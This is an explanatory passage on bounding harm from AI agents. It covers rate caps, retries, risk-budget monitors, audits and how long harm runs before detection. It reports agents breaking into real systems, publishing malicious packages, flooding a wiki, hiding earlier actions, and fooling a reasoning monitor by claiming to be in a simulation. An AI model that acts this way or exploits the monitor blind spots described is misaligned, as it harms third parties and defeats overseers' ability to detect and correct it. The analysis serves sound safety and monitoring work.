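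The second, shared bucket is not enough by itself, because one busy agent could empty it and block the other 999. Using both buckets limits each agent as well as the total. Someone still has to decide which agents wait when the shared bucket is empty.

Owners often accept individual caps that add up to more than they could serve at once, reasonably assuming that bursts rarely coincide. Suppose each of the thousand agents sends a burst in 1% of minutes. If the bursts are independent, usually between 4 and 16 agents are active in the same minute, and a platform with room for 25 almost never overflows. If one software update makes all the agents send their bursts together, the average load is unchanged, but in 1% of minutes the platform must handle a thousand bursts at once.

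A standard formula describes the cases in between. If each agent's load varies with standard deviation σ, and any two agents' loads have correlation ρ, the average load per agent over N agents has a standard deviation of

**σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)**

With no correlation, this falls from 0.1σ for 100 agents to 0.01σ for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls only from 0.33σ to 0.32σ. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for the worst outcomes of a fleet built on one model, where adding agents cannot reduce the shared part of the risk below a floor. Their numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how high that floor is for real agents.

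The sum of the individual caps bounds the total load however correlated the agents' behavior is, because it equals the load when every agent uses its full allowance. For the same reason, it is much larger than the load on an ordinary day.

A cap can itself cause a failure that affects many users. In its availability report for April 2026, GitHub (2026) describes a bug that applied a rate limit to all users when only one installation had triggered it. About 84% of requests for new agent sessions were delayed over four waves, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. A client software update contributed by causing three to four times as many requests to an internal address, which used up the limit faster.

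### Retries

When a request fails, most software tries again. Suppose an agent's tool, the gateway it calls and the service behind the gateway each make up to four attempts. If the database underneath is down, a single action causes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to it. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* warns about this case.

How much retries matter depends on how often requests fail. If each request to the database fails independently with probability f, one action causes on average

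**(1 − f^64) / (1 − f)**

requests:

| Requests that fail | Average requests per action |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

Retries do almost no harm while the database is healthy, but a great deal when it is nearly down. Overload causes failures, which lead to retries that add to the overload, so an outage can continue after its original cause has gone.

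If only one of the three layers retries, the maximum falls from 64 to 4. A *retry budget* lowers it further by limiting each layer's retries to, say, 10% of its normal requests. Three such layers multiply the load by at most 1.1³, or about 1.33. This cap holds even if the client doesn't know whether the server is overloaded.

A language-model agent adds another layer of retries, because the model may respond to an error message by calling the tool again, possibly with the request reworded. Four attempts at this layer would turn 64 requests into 256. A retry budget inside the tool's software would treat each new call as a fresh request, so the cap on turns or total calls has to cover these retries.

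### Slowing down from indirect signals

Caps set in advance waste capacity when few others are using the resource. *Congestion control* lets each sender adjust instead. No central authority tells computers on the internet how fast to send. Under the usual versions of TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, each sender works it out from its own packets:

- As long as acknowledgements keep arriving, it raises its rate by a small fixed amount per round trip.
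- When a packet goes missing, it takes this as a sign of congestion and cuts its rate sharply, traditionally by half.

Suppose two senders share a link that carries 100 packets per round trip, one sending 80 and the other 20. The link overflows and both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Both then add one packet per round trip until they fill the link again at 65 and 35. After the next cut they climb to 57.5 and 42.5. Each cut halves the gap between their rates and the equal increases leave it unchanged, so it shrinks from 60 to 30 to 15. Neither sender needs to know the link's capacity or that the other exists.

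This method relies on a signal, so it can fail when the signal is misleading or missing. A packet lost to radio noise makes the sender slow down unnecessarily. The sender also won't slow down for an overload that causes it no losses, such as one that affects only other people's jobs.

It also relies on everyone complying. If one of the two senders transmits 90 packets per round trip whatever happens, the other gets between 5 and 10. A sender who opens ten connections against somebody else's one gets about ten elevenths of the link. Most senders on the internet comply because operating systems have congestion control built in and few people change it. An operator can similarly build the slowdown into the software that carries an agent's requests, where the model can't override it. A resource owner still needs its own cap for each client, because it can't count on every operator to do this,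 as the people who tampered with their radar detectors showed.

Google's handbook gives a version for online services. Each client counts the requests it wanted to make over the last two minutes and the number that the server accepted. It then drops new requests itself with probability

**max(0, (requests − K · accepted) / (requests + 1))**

where K is usually 2. If the server accepted 300 out of 1,000, the client drops about 40% without sending them. Even a refusal costs the server some work, so this helps more than asking again and being refused.

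### GitHub in 2026

GitHub faced fast growth and faulty retries in the same summer. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), monthly commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. On 17 August the platform was wholly or partly unavailable for nearly eight hours. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests and 50% of downloads failed.

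AI agents probably account for a good part of the growth, though GitHub's post on the outage gives no cause for it. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* quotes the company's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, who wrote in April that agentic workflows had "accelerated sharply". GitHub had begun work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025 and decided four months later that it needed a thirtyfold increase. The same article quotes an executive at APIContext who attributes most of the increase in commits to AI tools. The article gives no figures to support this, and he recommends independent monitoring of services like GitHub, which his company sells. None of these sources suggests that agents exceeded their limits, and a large number of ordinary, permitted commits is enough to double the load.

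The growth explains why traffic reached a new peak, but other faults turned the peak into an outage. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) describes the sequence:

1. A helper process that handles network traffic for a service reached its limit on simultaneous requests and did not scale up.
2. Requests backed up until several load balancers in the same data centre, which spread traffic across servers, ran out of network capacity.
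3. The load balancers also carried the traffic for logging in, so services that otherwise worked began to reject their users.
4. Retries increased the load further and slowed the recovery.

Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) describes two separate retry faults, based on GitHub's root-cause analysis. GitHub's gateways retried too readily and overloaded the internal load balancers. Meanwhile, slow replies from one internal address triggered a hidden bug in the code editor VS Code, so that a single failed request for a login token could set off many more. Load on the service that issues tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

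The recovery times roughly indicate how much the editor's bug mattered. Most services were working again by 16:36 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, according to ITPro, but the token service took until 21:02. GitHub couldn't fix the editor on users' machines during the outage, so engineers blocked the token requests at the load balancers and then gradually let them back in.

A limit on each client would not necessarily have prevented this. If a million editors each sent one request every ten seconds, they would send 100,000 a second in total, but each would make only 360 an hour, far below the 5,000 that GitHub's API allows an ordinary user. Only a cap on the total, or a retry budget in every editor, would have stopped the load from growing tenfold.

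In its post, GitHub calls the outage a capacity failure at its core. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who wrote about overload protection for Google's handbook, disagrees in a comment reproduced in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026). He argues that no system has infinite capacity, so the root cause is that this one collapsed when demand exceeded its limits. In his view, it should have rejected the least important traffic, and clients should have slowed down when rejected. The evidence supports him at least on the token service, because few platforms keep ten times their normal capacity in reserve. GitHub comes closer to his view in its availability report, which names the failure to scale and the unbounded retries as the core weakness. The company has since begun applying retry budgets between its own services. It has also added more than 3 million processor cores, but if commits keep doubling every four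 months, even a threefold reserve will last only about six months.

Two other outages that month show how hard it is to choose the value of a cap. On 6 August, a routine deployment briefly reduced the capacity of GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated builds, and overloaded the rest of the system. Build machines then got stuck retrying jobs that no longer existed. Engineers had to raise some internal rate limits that were slowing the recovery. On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database behind the same service. Engineers throttled the incoming work by hand, but at first set the limit slightly too high to protect the database. GitHub now plans an automatic circuit breaker that will throttle the work when the database shows signs of stress. Unlike a fixed cap, the breaker will protect the database only if those signs appear in time.

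## Monitors with a risk budget

A monitor can score each of an agent's actions for risk, add up the scores and stop the run when the total reaches a limit, called a *risk budget*. Unlike a cap that counts every action, a risk budget counts only the risk that the monitor detects, so the agent can do a lot of harmless work. However, a harmful action that the monitor scores as harmless uses up none of the budget.

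### Keeping a running total

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. It has four steps:

1. Put a number on the risk of each action.
2. Add up the risk over the run.
3. Set a threshold for the total.
4. Compare the total with the threshold before allowing the next action.

The total matters because harm can build up from actions that the rules allow. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly restarts a service. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service down for everyone.

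Their own monitor counts tool calls, calls that change data or contact third parties, and the amount of text the model processes. It sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs on similar tasks, so each threshold would have interrupted about one in twenty of those runs. Because of these false alarms, the monitor holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider and multiplies the threshold by 1.5 instead of ending the run. After five interventions the threshold is 7.6 times its original value, so it isn't a firm limit. The only rules that always block an action are limits the user states, such as "at most three emails", and a list of permitted tools based on similar past tasks.

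On DTap, a benchmark that tests whether outside content can redirect the agent, this monitor reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% without lowering task completion. The paper is a preprint, and no independent group has tested the monitor.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget that only shrinks. Fixed rules and a language model together assign each step a cost, which the monitor subtracts from the budget. Before an action, the monitor samples possible outcomes and averages the cost of the worst ones, giving most weight to the most extreme. It then checks whether this average fits within the remaining budget.

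This average is a weighted form of the conditional value at risk described earlier. An action with an average of 8 fits within a budget of 10 at the start of the run, but not after earlier steps have used 3.

With Llama 3 70B, this monitor reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in outside content from 45.5% to 14.0%, and of attacks placed directly in the request from 87.8% to 43.5%. These results also come from a preprint that reports only its authors' own tests. The attacks that still succeeded show that keeping the scored risk within a budget does not guarantee that the actual harm stays within it.

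Some monitors track a recent rate instead of a total. *SafeHarness* (2026) computes the share of the last 20 actions in which its checks detected a violation, and examines later actions more strictly if that share exceeds 30%. This reacts quickly to a burst of violations. However, an agent with a detected violation in every fourth action would stay at 25% and could accumulate 250 violations in 1,000 actions without triggering the stricter checks. At that rate, a cumulative total would eventually exceed any fixed allowance.

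### How missed detections stretch the budget

Suppose the monitor catches each harmful event independently with probability r, its recall, and the first catch stops the agent. The agent reaches a k-th harmful event only if the monitor missed all k − 1 before it, which has probability (1 − r)^(k−1). Adding these probabilities gives

**expected harmful events = 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r**

The figure is lower if the task ends before the monitor catches anything.

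Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured recalls of about 0.86 and 0.20 for the same monitor with and without a memory of earlier actions. Under the formula, these give:

| | r = 0.86 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful events, including the one caught | 1.2 | 5 |
| Expected harmful events if the monitor blocks the one it catches | 0.16 | 4 |
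| Chance of more than ten harmful events | almost 0 | 11% |

If the monitor acts before execution, the lower recall therefore lets through about 25 times as much harm.

An operator may prefer to stop the agent only at the b-th catch, so that false alarms end fewer harmless runs. This raises the expected number of harmful events to b/r, where r is the monitor's recall. Suppose a monitor makes 20 checks per run, each with an independent 4% chance of a false alarm. Stopping at the first alarm ends 56% of harmless runs, while stopping at the third ends only about 4%. But with a recall of 0.20, waiting for the third catch raises the expected number of harmful events from 5 to 15.

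The calculation fails for any kind of harm the monitor never detects. In that case r is 0, the budget stays unused, and the agent continues until the task ends or it reaches a cap.

An average recall can hide this problem. Suppose a monitor always recognises some kinds of harm and never recognises others, and its average recall in tests is 86%. Suppose also that 100 agents each repeat one kind of harm, in the same proportions as in the tests. The monitor stops 86 agents at their first harmful event. The other 14 continue until they reach a cap of, say, 100 harmful actions each. The average is then

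0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 100 ≈ 14.9

harmful events per agent, not 1.2. A smaller risk budget would not stop those 14 agents any sooner, but a lower cap would.

### Harm per step and harm per run

A monitor can meet a per-step limit on harm and still allow harm in most runs. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, bounds the expected rate at which the agent executes harmful actions. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, explain why such a rate may be a poor measure of harm over a whole run. A run of 20 steps with one harmful step has a rate of 5%. If half of all runs are like this and the rest have no harmful steps, no run exceeds a 5% limit, yet half of them cause harm. Adding 80 harmless steps to a harmful run would lower its rate to 1% without reducing the harm.

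The controller by Overman and Bayati has the same weakness, since a 10% target allows ten harmful steps in a run of 100. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, recommends stopping an agent when it exhausts a budget for tool calls, text, time or risk. Its risk budget limits the probability that a single change breaks a rule. By the union bound, a limit of 0.1% per change keeps the risk for a whole run to at most 5%, but only if the run is capped at 50 changes.

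G-CARB limits harm per run directly. Its method is as follows:

1. *List the harms.* Before calibration, the designers fix which events count. In the main test these were data leaks and four kinds of action that hostile instructions can cause: financial, irreversible, social and security-related.
2. *Keep a ledger.* The ledger is 0 until the agent executes a listed harm and 1 from then on. It never decreases, even if the agent repairs the damage.
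3. *Score each proposed action.* A fixed formula gives a score between 0 and 1. In a simple case, sending data outside the organisation scores 0.37, or 0.99 if the data can be traced to a private record that the agent read earlier. The gate ends the run before the first action that scores above a threshold.
4. *Replay past runs.* For each possible threshold, the method finds where the gate would have stopped each of n logged runs and whether harm had already occurred by then.
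5. *Choose the threshold.* The method takes the highest threshold that satisfies

**(1 + past runs with harm before the stop) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

where α is the risk budget. The added 1 allows for the worst case in the next run.

With 492 past runs and a risk budget of 5%, a threshold qualifies only if harm occurs before the stop in at most 23 of those runs. With fewer than 19 past runs, no threshold qualifies at that budget.

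Yu and colleagues prove that the expected value of the ledger at the end of a new run is then at most α. Since the ledger is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that the run contains any listed harm. The bound holds however the steps within a run depend on one another. The operator doesn't need to know the gate's recall, because the replay counts the harm that the gate lets through.

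How much harm the budget allows also depends on the ledger's recall. If the ledger records a random 80% of harmful runs, a 5% budget allows harm in up to 6.25% of runs. The budget does not limit kinds of harm that are not on the list.

### What G-CARB achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tools may return hostile instructions. For each of two small language models, they calibrated the gate on half of 984 runs, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. For comparison, they also calibrated a second gate on the rate of harm per step. Both gates had a limit of 5%.

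| | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with harm, no gate | 13.3% | 22.5% |
| Runs with harm, gate with a limit per step | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Harmful steps reported by that gate | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Runs with harm, G-CARB | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Runs that G-CARB stopped | about 52% | 99% |

For Qwen2.5, the gate with a per-step limit stayed within that limit but did not prevent harm in a measurable share of runs. G-CARB stayed within its limit for both models, but for Qwen3 it did so by stopping nearly everything.

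The "G" stands for a graph that links each proposed action to earlier records, so that the scoring formula can ignore unrelated ones. On AgentDojo, picking the same number of earlier records at random worked about as well as using the graph. With random records, Qwen2.5 completed 16.8% of its tasks and Qwen3 completed 0.2%. Without a gate, Qwen2.5 completed 43.6%.

The graph helped in a set of artificial runs containing 80 leaks and 240 harmless near-misses. G-CARB stopped every leak and none of the harmless runs, while a gate that used the full history stopped a third of the harmless runs.

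In another artificial test, the gate failed when it couldn't recognise the harm. Half of the runs contained a leak, and two kinds of evidence could connect it to the private record. The gate stopped every leak when it had at least one kind, but when it had neither it stopped none, and harm returned to 50% of runs at the same threshold.

G-CARB is a preprint that only its authors have tested. Nobody has independently checked whether its ledger records harm correctly.

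### When future runs differ from past ones

The proof assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, which conformal shields also require. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calibrates how far an agent may depart from a policy known to be safe, and likewise warns that recalibration may be needed if the agent's tasks change.

In the Qwen2.5 test, the gate let harm through in about a quarter of the runs that would have been harmful without it. Suppose hostile instructions become more common, so that 40% of runs would be harmful without the gate, up from 13%. If the gate still lets the same fraction through, about 10.5% of runs will contain harm, twice the budget.

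Even without such a change, the bound is an average over possible calibration samples as well as future runs. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that such a bound can fail in a particular deployment if the variance is high. For example, an operator with 19 past runs and a 5% budget can accept a threshold only if none of those runs contains harm before the stop. A threshold that lets harm through in 10% of runs would pass this test 14% of the time.

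The gate must also not influence the agent before it stops the run. If it sent the agent a warning or a prompt to reconsider, as Du and colleagues' monitor does, the agent's later actions could change and the replay would no longer predict them. An operator would then have to collect new runs that include those messages.

Limiting the probability of harm in each run does not bound the total harm over many runs. With a 5% limit, 1,000 runs a day could include an average of 50 that cause harm. An agent that restarts after being stopped also gets a new budget each time. To bound the total, a resource owner would need a budget that carries over between runs, or a cap on how many runs an operator may start.

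### Harm built from permitted actions

Some harms can be recognised only by looking at several actions together. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent proposes to send the auditor a file. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the agent copied the full invoice rows into the file in an earlier step.

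The monitor records the agent's calls and their effects rather than relying on the agent's own account. Each new file inherits the history of everything that went into it. Before the agent takes an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares this history with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". A gate blocks violations and unknowns.

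The table gives the results for an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured recall on 80 cumulative cases and used separate sets of 120 for false alerts and unsafe executions.

| Monitor | Cumulative violations caught (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) | Unsafe executions (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | – | 52 |
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| Without file histories | 48 | 6 | 18 |
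| Without any cumulative state | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Full monitor, incomplete record | 51 | 8 | 8 |

With the full monitor, the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. A second agent, based on Qwen3 8B, completed 106 instead of 110, and its unsafe executions fell from 58 to 7.

The row for the incomplete record comes closest to the conditions an agent faces on somebody else's platform. Recall fell from 69 to 51 cases, but unsafe executions rose only from 6 to 8 because the gate treated missing evidence as a reason to block. As a result, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate work. This approach works only if the monitor can tell that something is missing, and a side effect on a server the monitor has never observed leaves no gap in its record.

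The recall of 0.86 is also less certain than it looks. The 80 cases are five scripted variants of each of 16 templates, so a monitor that fails on one variant may fail on all five. Such misses are not independent, but the 1/r formula requires them to be. The study is a preprint, and its authors wrote both the monitor and the test cases.

Two other preprints, again with tests only by their authors, also found that memory helps:

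- In *NEXUS* (2026), a monitor that judged each turn of a conversation separately missed every critical turn in cases where the harm spanned several turns. With memory of the session it caught all of them. The authors designed both the rules and the 120-session benchmark, which may partly explain the perfect score.
- *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) found a smaller gain from combining evidence across many conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, recall rose from 55% to 65.8% at a false alarm rate of 1.47%. That rate still means about 1.5 false alarms for every harmful conversation. Recall here is the share of whole attack campaigns detected, so it can't be used as r in the formula for single events.

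When a monitor raises an alarm, an operator may ask a person whether to approve the action instead of stopping the agent. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. The volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when shown an ordinary approval prompt, 32.5% when shown the user's instructions and a full log of events, and 24.2% when shown a summary of the proposed action's combined effect. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

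A reviewer who approves unsafe requests lowers the recall of the whole system. If the monitor catches 86% of harmful events and the reviewer rejects 76% of those, the effective recall is about 0.65, and the expected number of harmful events rises from 1.2 to 1.5. With the ordinary prompt, that number rises to 2.6. In practice, reviewers may do worse than the volunteers, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and people are less attentive when violations are rare.

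### A term for unobserved risk

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose giving unobserved risk its own term in the decision. Their rule allows an action only if

**S ≥ U + SB + RG + margin**

S estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, mainly from how well the action fits its usual pattern of behavior. The other three terms are meant to add up to an upper bound on the risk that nobody can see in a single action:

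| Term | What it estimates | How |
|---|---|---|
| U, uncertainty | How far the agent's behavior has drifted from a reference period | Compares the frequencies of recent outcomes and tool calls with earlier ones |
| SB, structural bias | Whether the system treats one group of people differently from the rest | Compares how often it blocks actions for each group |
| RG, reality gap | Whether harmless-looking actions form a harmful sequence | Searches a plan for four known patterns, such as several transfers that together exceed an approval limit |

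All three terms use recorded actions and decisions. They can reveal risks that a check on single actions would miss, but not harm that leaves no trace in the records. For example, a radio that has always interfered with a hidden receiver would have an estimated unobserved risk of zero, because it shows no drift, treats no group differently and matches none of the patterns.

Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle, not a theorem, and say that its three terms may not cover every kind of failure. They do not compute the sum. U is measured in bits, SB is a difference between two percentages, and RG is either yes or no. Their software instead computes a weighted average of how far the system is from its limits on drift, bias and instability, and checks the patterns separately. In one of their worked examples, the average is a healthy 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1 even though the limit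 on bias has been broken. A separate check on each limit detects this, but the average cannot serve as a bound.

The paper says that the estimate should err on the side of too much risk, but the rewards for adjusting the drift thresholds do the opposite. A false alarm scores −2 and a miss −1, while a correct block scores 1.5 and a correct approval 0.5. If q is the probability of a real anomaly, blocking has the higher expected score when

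1.5q − 2(1 − q) > −q + 0.5(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 50%. For an action that could permanently delete other people's data, a resource owner would want to block at a far lower probability.

The designers used simulation to set the drift thresholds so that the two drift checks together raise false alarms at most 1% of the time when behavior has not changed. This protects legitimate work but does not limit missed detections.

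The terms could still be useful as warnings. A rise in U would suggest that current runs no longer resemble the runs used to calibrate a gate such as G-CARB. But this too is a preprint, and its examples work through the equations with assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates, so readers cannot calculate how much harm would get through.

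## Estimating the harm that went unseen

A risk budget counts only the harm that a monitor reports. To find out how much the monitor misses, an operator can pick some of the agent's actions at random and have someone examine each closely. Even if this *audit* finds no harm, it puts an upper limit on how often the agent does harm.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a share q of all actions are harmful, and an auditor who recognises every harmful action checks n of them at random. The chance of finding none is (1 − q)^n. If q is large enough to push this chance below 5%, a clean audit rules that value out with 95% confidence. For small q this gives the *rule of three*:

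**q < 3/n**

If auditors check n randomly chosen actions and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the harmful share of all actions is below about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 rounded. After 300 clean audits, that limit is 1%, so an agent that took 100,000 actions could still have done harm in almost 1,000 of them.

Auditors also miss some harmful actions. If the auditor recognises only a share r of them, the limit becomes 3/(r · n). With r = 80%, 300 clean audits put the rate of harmful actions below 1.25%. The operator can measure r by planting known harmful actions in the sample. If the auditor recognises 40 of 50 planted actions, r is about 80%, but with so small a test it could be from 67% to 89%. Using 67% to be cautious raises the limit to 1.5%. The planted actions also have to resemble the real harm. An auditor who reads only the agent's log can't recognise a delay on somebody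 else's server, so the audit sets no limit on that kind of harm.

The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 if the audit finds one harmful action and to 6.3 if it finds two. With one harmful action among 300 audited, the upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1.6%.

The sample must be drawn from all the runs. Three hundred consecutive actions from one run may be harmless because that run went well. Auditing 300 whole runs avoids this problem, but the 1% is then an upper bound on the share of runs that contain harm rather than the share of actions that are harmful.

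Random audits are a poor way to find rare, severe harm. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training its models, for cases in which a model had broken into real systems. An automatic scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. Only the automatic scan checked the other 472 million. If auditors read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, about 470,000 serious cases could remain. They would have to read about 122 million to rule out even ten.

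A targeted search is the only practical option at that scale, but it doesn't bound how much it misses. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier search that covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

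### Comparing two monitors

Two monitors that work independently can reveal how much both of them miss. Suppose monitor A finds 40 harmful events, monitor B finds 30, and 20 events appear on both lists. B caught 20 of A's 40, so its recall seems to be 50%. B's 30 events are then half of the total, which must be 60:

**total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both**

One monitor found 40 events and the other found 30, with 20 found by both, so together they found 50 different events. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60, which means both monitors missed about 10. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

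The assumption most likely to fail is that the two monitors detect events independently. Suppose there were 40 more events of a kind that neither monitor can detect. Neither list would change and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100, with 50 events unseen instead of 10.

The estimate can be too low even when every event is detectable. Suppose 50 of 100 events are conspicuous and each monitor catches 80% of them, while the other 50 are subtle and each monitor catches 10%. Each monitor finds 45 events, and about 32 or 33 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 62, which is too low because the events that A caught are mostly conspicuous, so B's recall on them is higher than its recall overall.

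Anthropic found a likely source of such blind spots when it tested new monitors on the first three of its incidents. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. A second monitor reading the same text could easily make the same mistake. Network traffic or the resource owner's records would probably be a better second source, because the agent's explanations do not affect them.

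Other errors make the estimate too high. If 10 of A's 40 events are false alarms, the total should be 45, not 60. If the operator fails to match 5 of the 20 shared events, the estimate rises to 80. Matching is difficult when the two lists belong to different organisations. OpenAI and Hugging Face established that they were investigating the same intrusion only after finding the same stolen credentials in both sets of evidence.

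### Stopping a run or only recording it

Some monitors stop a run when they detect a problem, while others only record it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) shows why an analyst has to treat the two differently.

In Bouke's model, an agent makes repeated attempts at a task. An attempt can end the run in four ways: the agent completes the task, it stops safely, it *escapes* (causes an effect outside the scope its operator approved), or a monitor stops it. Otherwise the agent tries again. These endings are *competing hazards*, because a run that ends in one way can no longer end in another. If the chances are the same at every attempt, then

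**P(escape within K attempts) = (e/h) · (1 − (1 − h)^K)**

where e is the chance that an attempt ends in an escape and h is the chance that it ends the run in any way. Without a limit on attempts, the probability approaches e/h.

Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of an escape, and the agent never stops by itself. The table compares two monitors. The first has a 5% chance of stopping the run on each attempt, and the operator learns of every escape that still occurs. The second records half of the escapes but never stops the run.

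| | Runs that end in an escape | Escapes on record |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1/5 = 20% | – |
| Monitor that stops runs | 1/10 = 10% | 10% |
| Monitor that only records | 20% | 10% |

Both operators report a rate of 10%, but only the first monitor has prevented any harm.

Stopping a run also hides what the agent would have done next. The operator can partly reconstruct this if the log records the attempt at which each run ended. In the example, 1,000 monitored runs last 10 attempts each on average and produce 100 escapes, or 1 per 100 attempts. Without the monitor, they would last 20 attempts each and, at the same rate, produce 200 escapes. That estimate assumes that the monitor stops runs regardless of how dangerous they are. A useful monitor stops the most dangerous runs, so the true figure would be higher.

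A limit on attempts has a similar effect. If a test stops every run after ten attempts, the unmonitored agent in the example escapes in only 8% of runs. Someone who doesn't know about the limit could mistake this figure for the agent's escape rate in longer use. Bouke examined 102 published evaluations of agents and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing.

### Missing records

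The chance of an escape is itself a product:

**e = a · b**

The rate of successful escapes depends on how often the agent attempts something outside its scope and how often the environment lets the attempt succeed. A log that contains only successful escapes can't show whether a low rate is due to the agent's good behavior or a strong barrier. In one study that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. A log of successes would show a rate of 12%, although the rate could rise to 92% if the barrier failed.

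Only 23 of the 102 evaluations even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. Bouke also studied 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026. The reports omit how many attempts failed before one succeeded.

Each escape that a monitor misses lowers the estimated rate, and agents can lower it further by hiding what they did. In the British test runs described below, after someone publicly challenged an agent's proposed code change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

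When whole logs are missing, the operator can at least work out the range of possible rates. Suppose an operator has logs for 800 of 1,000 runs, and 8 of those contain harm:

- Treating the missing runs as harmless gives a rate of 0.8%.
- Leaving them out gives 1%. This is right only if they resemble the others.
- Treating them all as harmful gives 20.8%.

The existing logs can't narrow this range. But if the operator recovers a random 100 of the 200 missing logs from backups and finds no harm, the rule of three puts the harmful share of the missing runs below 3%. That limits the number of harmful missing runs to about 6 and the overall rate of harm to 1.4%.

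Public records of incidents also have gaps. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They traced the posts to OpenAI's agents using the wiki owner's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators had already begun deleting the pages in June.

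According to Fortune, OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the attack on Hugging Face, and the review covered only about a week. Even a careful review's count does not apply to weeks it did not cover.

### How long harm continues before somebody stops it

If an agent can do at most R harm per day, and somebody stops it T days after the harm begins, then

**harm before the stop ≤ R · T**

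A rate cap can supply R. T ends when the agent stops, which may be long after the first alarm.

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how a short T limits harm. During a test in which it was supposed to have no internet access, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry's own security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. At the same pace, about 360 systems would have run it in a day.

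Delays in other cases from 2026 were much longer:

| Case | Harm began | Operator found it | Affected party told | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June* | by 12 August | 10 September | up to 54 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | from 27 July | 3 to 4 months |
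| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | by 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| UK test runs | 25 July | 28 July | by August | 3 days |

*Australian time; 18 June in the United States.

In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it linked them to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face.

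The nine days leave out an earlier opportunity for OpenAI to intervene. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alarm about the same type of evaluation. On-call staff linked the activity to the agents but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI shut down the affected service and added protections, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. In Bouke's terms, the June alarm recorded a problem without stopping anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

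After the cause was found, OpenAI reported shutting down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but it then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

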